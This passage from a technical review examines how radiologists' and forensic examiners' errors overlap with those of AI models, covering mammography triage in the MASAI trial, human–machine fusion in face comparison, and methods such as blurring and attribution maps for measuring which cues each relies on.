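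Van Winkel and colleagues infer that the readers had more often overlooked a visible cancer, while the AI had more often detected something but scored it too low. If so, many of the human misses were lapses of attention, and a second radiologist could have caught them as well as a model could. The study's definitions also suggest this, since it counted a cancer as missed by humans if a single reader missed it, even if others found it. The 26 cancers are a narrow sample, and ten of the 11 human misses came from one hospital in Padua.

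Other studies broadly agree about what the models miss. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* (2020), an older study of 9,581 examinations, found that an AI system gave high risk scores to every cancer that appeared mainly as calcifications. According to the review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), six of the seven cancers that the system scored as low risk looked like spiculated masses, lumps with spikes radiating from the edge, and three of the seven were no larger than 7 mm. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, list the misses of another AI system and of five radiologists among 95 cancers:

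| Main finding on the mammogram | All cancers | Missed by at least one radiologist | Missed by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 68 | 7 | 7 |
| Asymmetry or denser area | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Distortion of the tissue | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Calcifications | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mass with calcifications | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The cancers the AI missed were again smaller, averaging 10 mm compared with 16 mm for those the radiologists missed. But the same cancer can appear in both columns of misses, so the table does not show how many cancers only the AI or only the radiologists found. The counts also conflict with other results in the study. If the AI missed eight of 95 cancers, it detected about 92%, but the study reports 83.6%. One radiologist detected 81.5%, which implies about 17 misses, more than the 15 listed for all five radiologists. The table is evidence that the AI and the radiologists miss different types of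 cancer, but it is weak evidence of how much those types differ.

A rule based on these patterns might send a radiologist the mammograms that could contain a small mass without calcifications. But when the model overlooks a small mass, the router has no sign that the mammogram might contain one. The types of cancer a model misses are also indirect evidence about the cues it uses, since it may miss small masses because it relies on different features from a radiologist or because it uses the same features less well. An experiment with blurred mammograms distinguishes these explanations better.

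Newer models seem to be changing how much their errors overlap with those of radiologists. Several AI systems for mammography score each examination from 1 to 10, with 10 the most suspicious. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of one such system on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a negative result, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The system had improved on cancers that radiologists already found, but not on those they missed. Such an upgrade makes human review less necessary but does little for patients whose cancers radiologists miss.

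### Risk-score triage in the MASAI trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used such a score to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination, or to screening supported by an AI system called Transpara. The system's developers had calibrated its score so that about a tenth of examinations would fall at each level from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

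The radiologists could see the score. For examinations that scored 8 or more, they could also display marks on suspicious areas, but were told to look at the images without the marks first. For the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In either group, a radiologist could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

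*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the results that required two years of follow-up. In the table below, sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening detected, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
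|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no noticeable rise in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more and narrowly did so, but it did not establish a decrease. The rates correspond to about 11 fewer interval cancers, compared with 76 more cancers found at screening. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and some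 might never have caused harm. However, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and Hernström and colleagues report no increase in the mildest grade of non-invasive cancer.

If the increase in cancers found is not due to chance, it must come from the score, the marks and the recall instruction, which are all forms of advice. Routing saved readings, but removing a second reading can hardly help anyone find more cancers. The trial did not separate the effects of advice and routing, because it had no third group that received the advice and kept double reading.

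The Norwegian data suggest why the loss from single reading was small enough for the advice to outweigh it. In the BreastScreen Norway sample, 69 of the 949 screen-detected cancers had an AI score below 10 and would have had only one reader under MASAI's rule. Both radiologists had marked 48 of these as suspicious, and only one had marked the other 21. A single reader chosen at random would have missed about half of the 21, or roughly 1% of all screen-detected cancers. In the comparison of software versions, 12.9% of screen-detected cancers scored below 10 with version 1.7, which MASAI used. If radiologists disagreed on the same proportion of these, the loss would be about 2%.

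MASAI's router uses the model's score and no measure of cues. The score reflects how suspicious the model rates the image, and a second radiologist reads the highest-scoring examinations because cancer is most likely there. Unlike the CoDoC system, which routes by expected accuracy, the router does not estimate whether a radiologist would judge the case better than the model. It also does not estimate whether the two would rely on different evidence. A small mass that the model underrates can receive the same score of 6 as a healthy breast. This was acceptable in the trial because a radiologist read every examination, but for the same reason the trial provides little evidence about which cases a model could decide alone. The trial also cannot show error overlap, because each woman went through only one of the two procedures and nobody knows what the other would have found.

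*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a proposal in which the model decides some cases alone. Norwegian researchers ran an AI system on 30,724 examinations with tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography, and simulated a programme in which a radiologist would see only those the AI rated high risk. This would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Radiologists had found these cancers, but in this design no person would look at those examinations. Lowering the risk threshold would recover some of the missed cancers but would also send radiologists many more examinations of healthy women.

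### How the reference standard changes the overlap

In all the data with counts, a person and a model share some but not all of their errors. The table below applies the measures from the previous section. The last column gives the proportion of the model's errors on which the person was right.

| Cases and person | Both right | Only person right | Only model right | Both wrong | κ | Model errors a person could correct |
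|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,261 heart rhythms, average cardiologist | 1,023 | 40 | 159 | 39 | 0.21 | 51% |
| 143 cancers within a year of screening, radiologists | 79 | 21 | 17 | 26 | 0.38 | 45% |
| 454 cancers in the second breast, radiologists | 205 | 38 | 66 | 145 | 0.54 | 21% |
| 1,254 Norwegian screening and interval cancers, two radiologists | 880 | 69 | 122 | 183 | 0.56 | 27% |

In the Norwegian row, the model counts as right if it gave a cancer the top score. This standard is generous to the model, because a system that recalled every woman with a top score would raise far more false alarms than radiologists do. The difference between the first two breast cancer rows could be partly due to chance, because one of them includes only 143 cancers.

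Some of the variation comes from the task and some from the way each study collected its cases. Of the 1,254 Norwegian cancers, 949 were found at screening, so the radiologists were by definition right about all of them. A study that used only those 949 would find no joint errors and a κ of 0, and the model would seem to have nothing to add. The other 305 were interval cancers, which include every case in which only the model was right and every case in which both were wrong. The researchers could include them because they waited to see who developed cancer after screening, and doing so raises κ from 0 to 0.56 with the same readers, model and images.

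The cancers in the second breast show the opposite effect. If the study had included only those that the radiologists or the AI detected on the mammogram, it would have left out the 145 joint misses, and κ would have been −0.18 instead of 0.54. The radiologists and the AI would then have seemed to complement each other almost ideally. But some joint misses occur because the tumour leaves no visible trace on the mammogram, not because both misread it. *Mammographically occult breast cancers detected with AI-based diagnosis supporting software* (2022) found that an AI system could detect 31.3% of cancers that had been invisible to radiologists on mammograms, mostly in dense breasts. For the rest, an ultrasound scan may be more useful than another look at the same image, because it gives the reviewer different evidence.

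The three breast cancer rows also leave out women without cancer, who make up more than 99% of those screened. Workload depends heavily on whether a model and a radiologist raise false alarms about the same women, which cannot be determined from cancer detection rates. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, an AI system alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026). But when the AI replaced one of the two radiologists, 38% more cases needed a joint decision, Sossavi and colleagues report. The AI may have flagged different healthy women than a second radiologist would have, or simply more of them. Either way, people had to resolve the additional disagreements, which took up some of the time the AI had saved.

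## Error overlap in forensic comparison

Forensic examiners often judge whether two images or traces come from the same person. They may compare a frame from a security camera with a passport photograph, a fingerprint from a crime scene with a print on file, or a voice on a recorded call with a known voice. In tests of face comparison, the researchers know who is in each photograph, so they can mark the answers without another expert's opinion. Many medical results are weaker because their reference labels depend on such opinions.

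A face recognition model uses a neural network to turn each photographed face into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It then compares two faces by measuring how close their embeddings are, for instance by adding up the differences between corresponding numbers, so that a small total means similar faces. The four networks tested in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) used between 320 and 4,096 numbers per face. None of these numbers has to correspond to anything an examiner would look for, such as the shape of an ear.

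To turn the similarity score into a decision, the operator has to set a threshold. A stricter threshold accepts fewer false matches but misses more true ones. The AUC allows people and models to be compared without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random pair of photographs of one person scores higher than a random pair showing two different people. People can have an AUC too, if they rate how sure they are that two photographs show the same person. But two AUCs, like two accuracy figures, don't show how often people and models make errors on the same pairs.

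### Examiners, super-recognisers and four networks

Phillips and colleagues gave 184 people and four networks 20 pairs of photographs, 12 of the same person and eight of different people. The people rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The participants included forensic facial examiners, who make rigorous comparisons that courts can use; reviewers, who make faster comparisons that can give investigators leads; and super-recognisers, who have exceptional natural ability with faces. Fingerprint examiners and students served as control groups. Everyone except the students had three months to finish and could use software tools.

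| Group | Number of people | Median AUC | Network with the closest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | Second 2017 network (0.96) |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | First 2017 network (0.85) |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | First 2017 network (0.85) |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 2016 network (0.76) |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 2015 network (0.68) |

Individual scores varied widely. Each of the three specialist groups included someone who scored below the median student, and every group except the students included someone with a perfect score.

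The researchers then rescaled the networks' scores to the range of the human ratings and averaged them with each examiner's ratings. With the best network, the median AUC was 1.0, so at least half of these combinations ranked every pair correctly. Averaging two examiners' ratings was less accurate, and it took four examiners to reach the same median. Combining an examiner with the network also reduced confident mistakes more than combining two examiners did. Such mistakes are the most dangerous in court, although examiners working alone gave the top rating to only 0.9% of different-person pairs.

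The comparison with two examiners partly controls for noise. But the best network was also more accurate than the typical examiner, so adding it could have helped more than adding a second examiner even if it made the same kinds of mistakes. The weaker networks are more informative. The 2016 network had an AUC of only 0.76, compared with 0.93 for a typical examiner, yet the test found no clear difference between adding that network and adding a second examiner. The most likely explanation is that the network's errors overlapped less with the first examiner's. Ties may also have contributed, because a seven-point scale gives many pairs the same score and a reasonably good continuous score can separate them. The 2015 network was too weak to help.

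The test was small, however. Comparing each of the 12 pairs of one kind with each of the eight of the other gives 96 comparisons, and the best network's AUC of 0.958 means it ordered four of them wrongly. A single same-person pair with too low a score could account for all four errors, and therefore for the whole improvement from 0.958 to 1.0. The researchers also selected the 20 pairs from a much larger collection using the errors of earlier algorithms, students and examiners, so the overlap on this test is a poor guide to the overlap in ordinary casework.

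Phillips said in a press release from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reprinted in Neuroscience News as *Face Recognition Experts Perform Better with AI as Partners*, that a gain from combining two sources shows that they use different strategies, but cautioned that it "does not explain how the strategies are different". The first claim is a little too strong, because averaging can also produce a gain by reducing noise.

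*Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that examiners' ratings agreed more with each other than super-recognisers' did. This may help explain why super-recognisers gained so much from a second opinion in the 2018 study, where averaging two of their ratings raised the median AUC from 0.83 to 0.98. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* (Yates, 2026) hid the faces and let specialists uncover one feature at a time. The specialists often made accurate identifications after seeing one or two features, and they strongly preferred ears. A network may or may not use ears in the same way.

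Ratings of individual pairs provide more direct evidence of a difference. On an international proficiency test of 20 pairs of photographs, people and ten networks broadly agreed on which photographs of the same person looked most alike. For photographs of different people, there was a weak negative correlation, so the networks tended to give lower similarity ratings to the pairs that people rated as more alike. If this holds more widely, people and networks would mistake different pairs of strangers for the same person, and routing depends on such differences. However, the test included only seven pairs of strangers.

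### The proximal accuracy rule

Because individuals differ so much, a network may benefit from some examiners' judgments but not others'. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) investigated whose judgments a laboratory should combine with a machine's. They reused the answers of 27 examiners, 32 students and 14 untrained people who had attended a forensic meeting. These 73 people had looked at 84 pairs of photographs for 30 seconds each and rated each pair from 1 (sure it is the same person) to 5 (sure it is not). Half of the pairs showed the same person.

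The machine was a network from 2015. To average its scores with the ratings, the researchers first stretched them to the same scale:

*rescaled score* = (*score* − *lowest score*) / (*highest score* − *lowest score*) × (*highest rating* − *lowest rating*) + *lowest rating*

Here the score is the distance between the two embeddings. If the distances range from 10 to 30 and the ratings from 1 to 5, a distance of 15 is rescaled to 2. If a person gives the same pair a 4, the fused rating is 3. The two extreme scores determine the whole scale, so one unusual pair can compress the other scores and reduce the machine's influence. A laboratory with a single case would have to take the extremes from an earlier test.

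Phillips and colleagues define the fusion benefit as the AUC of the averaged ratings minus the AUC of the more accurate party. Across the 73 pairings of a person with the machine, this benefit fell steeply as the gap in accuracy grew (r = −0.90). The same was true across all 2,628 pairs of people, though the correlation was weaker (r = −0.74). Their proximal accuracy rule is therefore to combine two judgments only when the two parties are similarly accurate. Earlier research had found the same pattern among doctors diagnosing breast and skin cancer.

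Part of the correlation follows from the definitions. The machine was more accurate than most of the people, and for those people both the gap and the benefit are measured against the machine's AUC. Among them, the correlation shows only that fusion works better with more accurate people, as expected. It is more useful to know how large the gap can be before fusion does harm.

The researchers tried a range of limits on the AUC gap between a person and the machine. For each limit, they fused the machine with everyone whose gap was within it and used the machine alone in place of everyone else. Average accuracy peaked at a limit of 0.092, so a person with an AUC of 0.855 could still improve a machine with an AUC of 0.947. They use the term "critical fusion zone" for the range of gaps in which fusion helps. They then repeated the analysis with the 20 pairs and the best network from the 2018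 study.

| | 84 pairs, 2015 network | 20 pairs, 2017 network |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 184 |
| Correlation between gap and benefit | −0.90 | −0.85 |
| Best limit on the gap | 0.092 | 0.188 |
| Mean AUC, machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Mean AUC, machine fused with everyone | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Mean AUC, machine fused only with people within the limit | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Mean AUC, best set of human pairs | 0.973 | 0.961 |

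On the 84 pairs, about two thirds of the gain over the machine alone came from fusion and one third from selecting people. Selection helped the worst combinations more. When the researchers fused the machine with everyone, 18 of the 73 combinations (24.66%) did worse than the machine alone, and the worst had an AUC of 0.874. With selection, no combination fell below the machine's AUC of 0.947. In the replication, where many people were much less accurate than the machine, fusing it with everyone made average accuracy lower than the machine's alone.

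The last row of the table weakens the case for pairing people with a machine. An algorithm paired people to make their averaged ratings as accurate as possible, and on the 84 pairs of photographs these human pairs did as well as the selected people with the machine. This comparison favors the human pairs, because the algorithm chose them based on how well they had done. Random pairs of people had a mean AUC of 0.946. Still, a gain from fusion with the 2015 network is not good evidence that the network contributed something no human partner could have.

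### Selecting people and selecting cases

A laboratory could use the proximal accuracy rule to decide which examiners should work with the machine, but the rule would treat all of an examiner's cases alike. It cannot identify the photographs on which the examiner is right and the machine is wrong. An examiner outside the critical fusion zone might be right in several cases that the machine gets wrong, but the rule would discard those answers along with the wrong ones.

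The reported benefit of selection is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the limit that gave the highest average accuracy and then reported that average for the same people and photographs. Some of the 0.007 improvement over fusing everyone may therefore be luck. A stricter test would choose the limit on one set of photographs and apply it to another. The replication instead used a newly chosen limit, which was twice as large.

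A simple model helps explain why the limit is not a constant. Suppose that the person's and the machine's scores follow bell curves and are equally variable, and let ρ be the correlation between them, as in the model of Steyvers and colleagues. An average that gives both equal weight is then more accurate than the machine alone only if

*person's signal* / *machine's signal* > √(2(1 + ρ)) − 1

When the AUCs are converted to signal strengths, the limits of 0.092 and 0.188 correspond to ρ values of about 0.37 and 0.02. The first value is close to what Steyvers and colleagues measured between people and image classifiers. The second would mean nearly independent errors, but an estimate from 20 pairs is too imprecise to support that. Rescaling by the extremes also doesn't guarantee equal variability. The calculation does show that the width of the zone depends on error overlap as well as accuracy.

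The width also depends on the weights. In this model, a less accurate person never makes the combination worse if the average gives that person's rating the right weight. The harm comes from giving a less accurate rating the same weight as a more accurate one. Excluding the least accurate people is a crude fix because it sets their weight to zero, when a weighted average might still draw some useful information from their ratings. However, a laboratory would need enough test results to estimate the weights.

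Even the gap in accuracy between a person and a machine depends on the photographs. The 2015 network beat most people on the 84 pairs, with an AUC of 0.947, but only matched the median student on the 20 pairs in 2018, with an AUC of 0.68. Fusing it with an examiner on those 20 pairs brought no improvement. A laboratory would therefore have to test both the person and the machine on photographs like those in its own casework, because a person could be inside the zone on one kind of image and outside it on another.

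### What remains as face recognition improves

Networks from 2015 and 2017 do not represent current systems well. NIST continually tests algorithms that developers submit, and in slides with results up to 2026, NIST's Grother describes "broad durable gains" in accuracy and warns against using old algorithms. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, more than 350 algorithms have entered NIST's test of one-to-one comparison. The one ranked 112th on border photographs missed 1.08% of true matches at a threshold that accepted one in a million comparisons between strangers. The average person misjudges 20% to 30% of comparisons of unfamiliar faces. The photographs differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the difference is very large.

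As the machine improves, the critical fusion zone should shrink. In the model above, with a ρ of 0.37, an equal-weight average of the machine and the median examiner from 2018 (AUC 0.93) would outperform the machine alone only if the machine's AUC on the same photographs were below about 0.988. With a ρ of 0.02, the limit rises to about 0.9997. Whether fusion with an examiner would improve on current algorithms therefore depends heavily on error overlap, which NIST's accuracy figures don't measure.

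Deferral could still help where averaging does not, if people can correctly identify the few faces that the machine gets wrong. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* argues that face recognition is often more accurate than people, that its errors occur on challenging cases, and that people may be unable to correct them. People also sometimes override correct matches.

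The prospects for human review differ between missed matches and false ones. NIST (2019) attributed most of the remaining errors in face database searches to ageing over many years, facial injuries and poor images. For at least 5% of images, the search often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones, so a person had to decide. The weak score identified which cases to review. Algorithms have improved since, so the share is probably smaller now.

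False matches come with fewer warning signs. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that they occur mainly because two people have similar faces, even when the images are pristine. The machine's score is high, and nothing about the photographs looks wrong. An examiner could correct such an error only by noticing a difference that the machine had missed or underweighted. The negative correlation on the proficiency test would matter most here, if a larger test confirmed it. Overlap measured on one demographic group may not apply to another, since *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that performance differences between groups persisted in NIST's September 2026 results.

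*Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that, in tests by NIST and other bodies, poor quality scores do not always predict failures. A router that sent examiners the worst photographs would use some of the review budget on faces that the machine recognises anyway. It would also leave the machine to decide about lookalikes in perfect photographs.

Searching a larger database turns up more lookalikes. If each comparison had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a search of ten million faces would return about ten strangers. Operators can reduce false matches by setting a stricter threshold. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that a leading algorithm missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a setting that gave false matches in one in 1,000 searches for people who were not in the database.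 For police investigations after a crime, however, NIST describes searches without a threshold. Investigators then receive the closest candidates however weak the match, and if the right person isn't in the database, all of them are strangers. These candidates are much harder to distinguish from the person sought than random faces are, so an examiner's accuracy on random pairs would overstate how many false candidates the examiner could reject.

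### Fingerprints and voices

Fingerprint work divides the task between people and machines in a similar way. A latent print is a mark left unintentionally, often smudged or incomplete. An algorithm searches a database for similar prints and returns a ranked list of candidates, which an examiner compares with the mark. NIST notes in a report on one such algorithm that a higher threshold probably leaves fewer candidates to review manually.

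In NIST's 2026 tests, the developer ROC reported that its fingerprint algorithm put the right person first in 98.2% of searches, and Innovatrics reported 98.6% for its own, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia emphasizes speed advantage in latest NIST ELFT fingerprint evaluation* (2026). These figures are for the algorithms alone, so examiners might recognise all of the prints in the remaining 1.4% to 1.8% of searches, or none of them. The 2018 study can't show which, because its 53 fingerprint examiners compared only faces.

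The list of candidates also limits what a reviewer can correct. An examiner can still choose the right person's print if the search ranks it second, but cannot find a print that the search never returned, even if examiners and algorithms use very different cues. A study of error overlap would therefore have to separate ranking errors, which examiners can correct, from missing prints, which they cannot.

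NIST also evaluates speaker recognition, in which a system decides whether two recordings contain the same voice. Accuracy figures for such systems would not show whether they make the same errors as people. In the face studies, people and networks judged the same comparisons, and Phillips and colleagues made their anonymised data available, so other researchers can count the shared errors, which the published AUCs do not measure. Without such counts for fingerprints and voices, the argument for routing those cases by error overlap rests on an analogy with faces.

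## Measuring which cues each relies on

Counting errors shows which cases a model gets wrong but not why. Researchers have tried to find out why by changing cases and seeing how the answers change, by comparing maps of where a person looked with maps of what a model was sensitive to, and by deleting parts of a case to see whether the model's output changes. Cue divergence is the measured difference between the cues a person relies on and those a model relies on. Calculating it requires measuring both, but many studies measure only the model.

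### Changing the case and watching the answers

This method removes one known kind of information from a set of cases and measures how this affects people's answers and the model's. If it affects only people's answers or only the model's, people and the model relied on different information, at least on average for that type of case.

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, did this by blurring mammograms. An image consists of coarse patterns, such as broad light and dark areas, and fine ones, such as sharp edges and tiny specks. Their filter weakened the fine patterns most. A pattern that repeats *f* times per millimetre of breast kept this fraction of its strength:

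*remaining strength* = exp(−*f*² / 2*f*₀²)

The constant *f*₀ sets the severity. A pattern at *f*₀ keeps about 61% of its strength, and one twice as fine keeps about 14%. The researchers used eight severities, equivalent to wavelengths between 0.17 and 4 mm, as well as the original images.

Ten radiologists read the same 720 examinations and decided whether each breast contained cancer. Each radiologist saw each examination only once, at a random level of blurring, because remembering a sharp version could have influenced the reading of a blurred one. The researchers gave the same examinations to five neural networks at all nine levels of blurring. The networks used a design from 2019, so the results are dated and current systems may use other cues, but the same method can be applied to newer models.

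Each radiologist's answers covered only a ninth of the combinations of examination and severity. A statistical model therefore had to separate the effect of the blur from differences between readers and between cases:

*probability of answering "cancer"* = σ(*b* + *μ* + *γ* + *ν*)

Here *b* is the general tendency to answer "cancer" for that type of lesion, *μ* is the effect of the individual case, *γ* is the effect of that severity of blur on that type of lesion, and *ν* is the reader's own tendency. The logistic function σ turns the sum into a probability. If the other three terms add up to zero, the probability is 50% without blur and 27% when *γ* is −1. The researchers used *γ* to measure confidence. They also used the fitted model to fill in the missing answers, then measured how well the answers separated malignant cases from the rest.

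They analysed microcalcifications, which look like tiny white specks, separately from soft-tissue lesions, which include masses, asymmetries and distortions of the tissue.

| Type of lesion | Effect of blur on radiologists | Effect on networks trained on sharp images | Effect on networks trained on blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications | Less confident, worse separation | Less confident, worse separation | Slightly smaller, but still present |
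| Soft-tissue lesions | Almost none | Less confident, worse separation | Separation nearly unchanged |

For microcalcifications, both the radiologists and the networks needed fine detail, so the experiment couldn't show that they used different cues. A separate study, *How does image quality affect radiologists' perceived ability for image interpretation*, supports this result for radiologists. It found that lower resolution reduced their perceived ability more for calcifications than for soft-tissue cases. For soft-tissue lesions, the networks relied on fine detail that the radiologists did not need. When Makino and colleagues pooled the two types of case, the radiologists and networks seemed equally sensitive to blur. A study that doesn't separate types of case can therefore miss a real difference in cues, and choosing the types takes medical knowledge.

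The last column of the table matters most for routing. A network might do worse on blurred images simply because it was never trained on them, so the researchers also trained networks on blurred images. On soft-tissue lesions, these networks separated malignant from other cases about as well as the original networks did on sharp images. The original networks had used the fine detail, but coarser information would have been enough. So a model can rely on a cue that people ignore and still have no useful evidence that people lack.

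The radiologists' apparent indifference to blur is less certain, because the test set had only 30 malignant soft-tissue lesions. Ten readers and nine levels of blur gave about 33 readings of such lesions per level, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Makino and colleagues also examined where in the images the networks found the fine detail they used. Seven radiologists read 120 of the examinations and marked up to three of the most suspicious regions in each image of a breast they judged malignant. The researchers then blurred the inside of these regions, the outside, or the whole image. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring the outside affected the networks about as much as blurring everything, while blurring the inside had a smaller effect. Much of the detail the networks used therefore seems to have come from outside the regions radiologists found most suspicious. But the area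 outside the marks was much larger, and the experiment did not control for size, so some of the effect may come from blurring more of the image.

### Comparing maps

A map comparison can produce a score for a single case. It compares a map of where a person looked, or what they marked, with a map of where the model was sensitive. The score measures how much the two maps overlap, which is much weaker evidence of which cues each relies on than a changed answer.

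An eye tracker can produce the person's map by recording where they look and for how long. People can also mark regions themselves. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) had 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries trace areas of chest X-rays with a cursor while explaining their reasoning. This records what they chose to point at, not how their eyes moved. The model's map comes from an attribution method, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. One simple method calculates how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter.

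Two common overlap scores treat each map as a set of selected regions:

*intersection over union* = *regions in both maps* / *regions in at least one map*

*Dice score* = 2 × *regions in both maps* / (*regions in the person's map* + *regions in the model's map*)

If each map selects 20 regions and they share 8, intersection over union is 8/32, or 0.25, and the Dice score is 16/40, or 0.40. Unrelated maps can also score above 0 on both measures because some regions overlap by chance. In an image with 100 regions, two random selections of 20 share 4 on average, which gives a Dice score of 0.20.

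The scores also depend on how much of the image counts as selected. In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026) compared attribution maps with experts' marks on 20 heart recordings, using the threshold that gave the highest Dice score. Their best average was 0.56. If an expert marks half of a recording, a map that highlights all of it scores 0.67 without separating the marked half from the rest.

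Scores for graded maps need no threshold, but they can contradict each other. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of vision model with eye-tracking data, including one radiologist's gaze on chest X-rays. For one kind of model, the overlap between the distributions was almost perfect, but the correlation was close to zero. This can happen when both maps are spread thinly over the whole image and their small peaks are in different places.

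People's maps also differ from each other, which limits how closely any model could match them. In the data from Sharma and colleagues, two readers' tracings of the same X-ray had an average intersection over union of 0.60. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) tracked the gaze of five radiologists on 41 chest X-rays and found average correlations between them of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Masked Training for Robust Arrhythmia Detection from Digitalized Multiple Layout ECG Images*, asked two cardiologists to pick the 20 most relevant segments in each of 20 heart recordings. The cardiologists' choices overlapped by 41.8%, while the model's overlapped by 20.5% with one cardiologist's and 36.0% with the other's. A hospital that compared the model with only one of them would find either a large divergence or little more than the disagreement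 between the two cardiologists, depending on which one it chose.

### Why looking is not relying

A radiologist may look at a region for a long time and then dismiss it, but the region still appears on the gaze map just as a tumour does. *Following the Diagnostic Trace* (2026) notes that radiologists sometimes fixate on suspicious-looking areas that contain no lesion.

Looking in the right place also doesn't guarantee the right answer. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) uses a classification of radiologists' errors that Kundel and colleagues introduced in 1978. The reader never looks at the abnormality in a search error, looks at it without noticing it in a recognition error, and notices it but misinterprets it in a decision error. Only search errors leave a gap in the gaze map. The report describes something like a decision error in the developers' own model, which attended to the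 right region of chest X-rays but still answered wrongly.

Even if a person and a model rely on the same region, they may use different features of it. A radiologist might judge the overall shape of a mass while a network responds to the texture of its edge. Their maps would match, but the blurring experiment would show a difference.

Overlap can be higher when the answers differ. In the study by Dobiczek and colleagues, the average Dice score was 0.57 when the model and the experts disagreed about the diagnosis and 0.50 when they agreed. With only 20 recordings, that difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support using low overlap as a sign of disagreement. Sharma and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Training a model on the radiologists' tracings as well as their spoken reasoning, rather than on the reasoning alone, raised its accuracy from 52.3% to 62.7% but lowered the average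 correlation between its attribution maps and the tracings from 0.083 to −0.004. Either the model had learned from the tracings without relying on the same areas of the image, or the maps failed to show what it had learned.

### Thirteen maps of the same model

The choice of attribution method can matter more than what the model does. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Local Inspection* using heart recordings. Medical guidelines specify which part of the heartbeat reveals each condition. They trained four networks, each to recognise one condition, and applied 13 attribution methods to the cases in which each network correctly detected its condition.

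Myocardial ischaemia, a poor blood supply to the heart muscle, shows mainly in the ST segment, a low stretch of the trace between two taller waves. A method called LRP-ε assigned 4.6% of the relevance to this segment, a modified version assigned 63.8%, and random maps assigned 38.1%. The researchers corrected for chance with a formula of the same form as κ:

*normalised coverage* = (*share in the segment* − *share expected by chance*) / (1 − *share expected by chance*)

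This gives −54% for the original method and 41.5% for the modified one. Both used the same network and recordings, so the difference can only come from the methods. Nine of the 13 scored below chance on at least one condition.

Many of these methods multiply the model's sensitivity by the size of the signal or its distance from a baseline, so tall waves receive much of the relevance whether or not the model relies on them. The modified version uses only whether the signal is positive or negative. The bias is easy to miss when the diagnostic feature lies in a tall wave. For right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, LRP-ε put 97.0% of the relevance in the region the guidelines specify, so a developer who tested it only on that condition would have considered it excellent.

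The modified version may also be wrong about the network. It highlights what a cardiologist would expect to see, but the network could be using something else. Gumpfer and colleagues measured this kind of plausibility but did not test whether the maps were faithful to the network's calculations. They also point out that if all the methods agreed on a region outside the guidelines, the maps alone would not show whether the network had learned a shortcut or the methods shared a bias.

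### Deleting the region

Ablation tests the model itself by removing or replacing a region of a case's input and measuring how the model's output changes. If replacing one region changes the output more than replacing another of equal size, the output depends on something in the first region.

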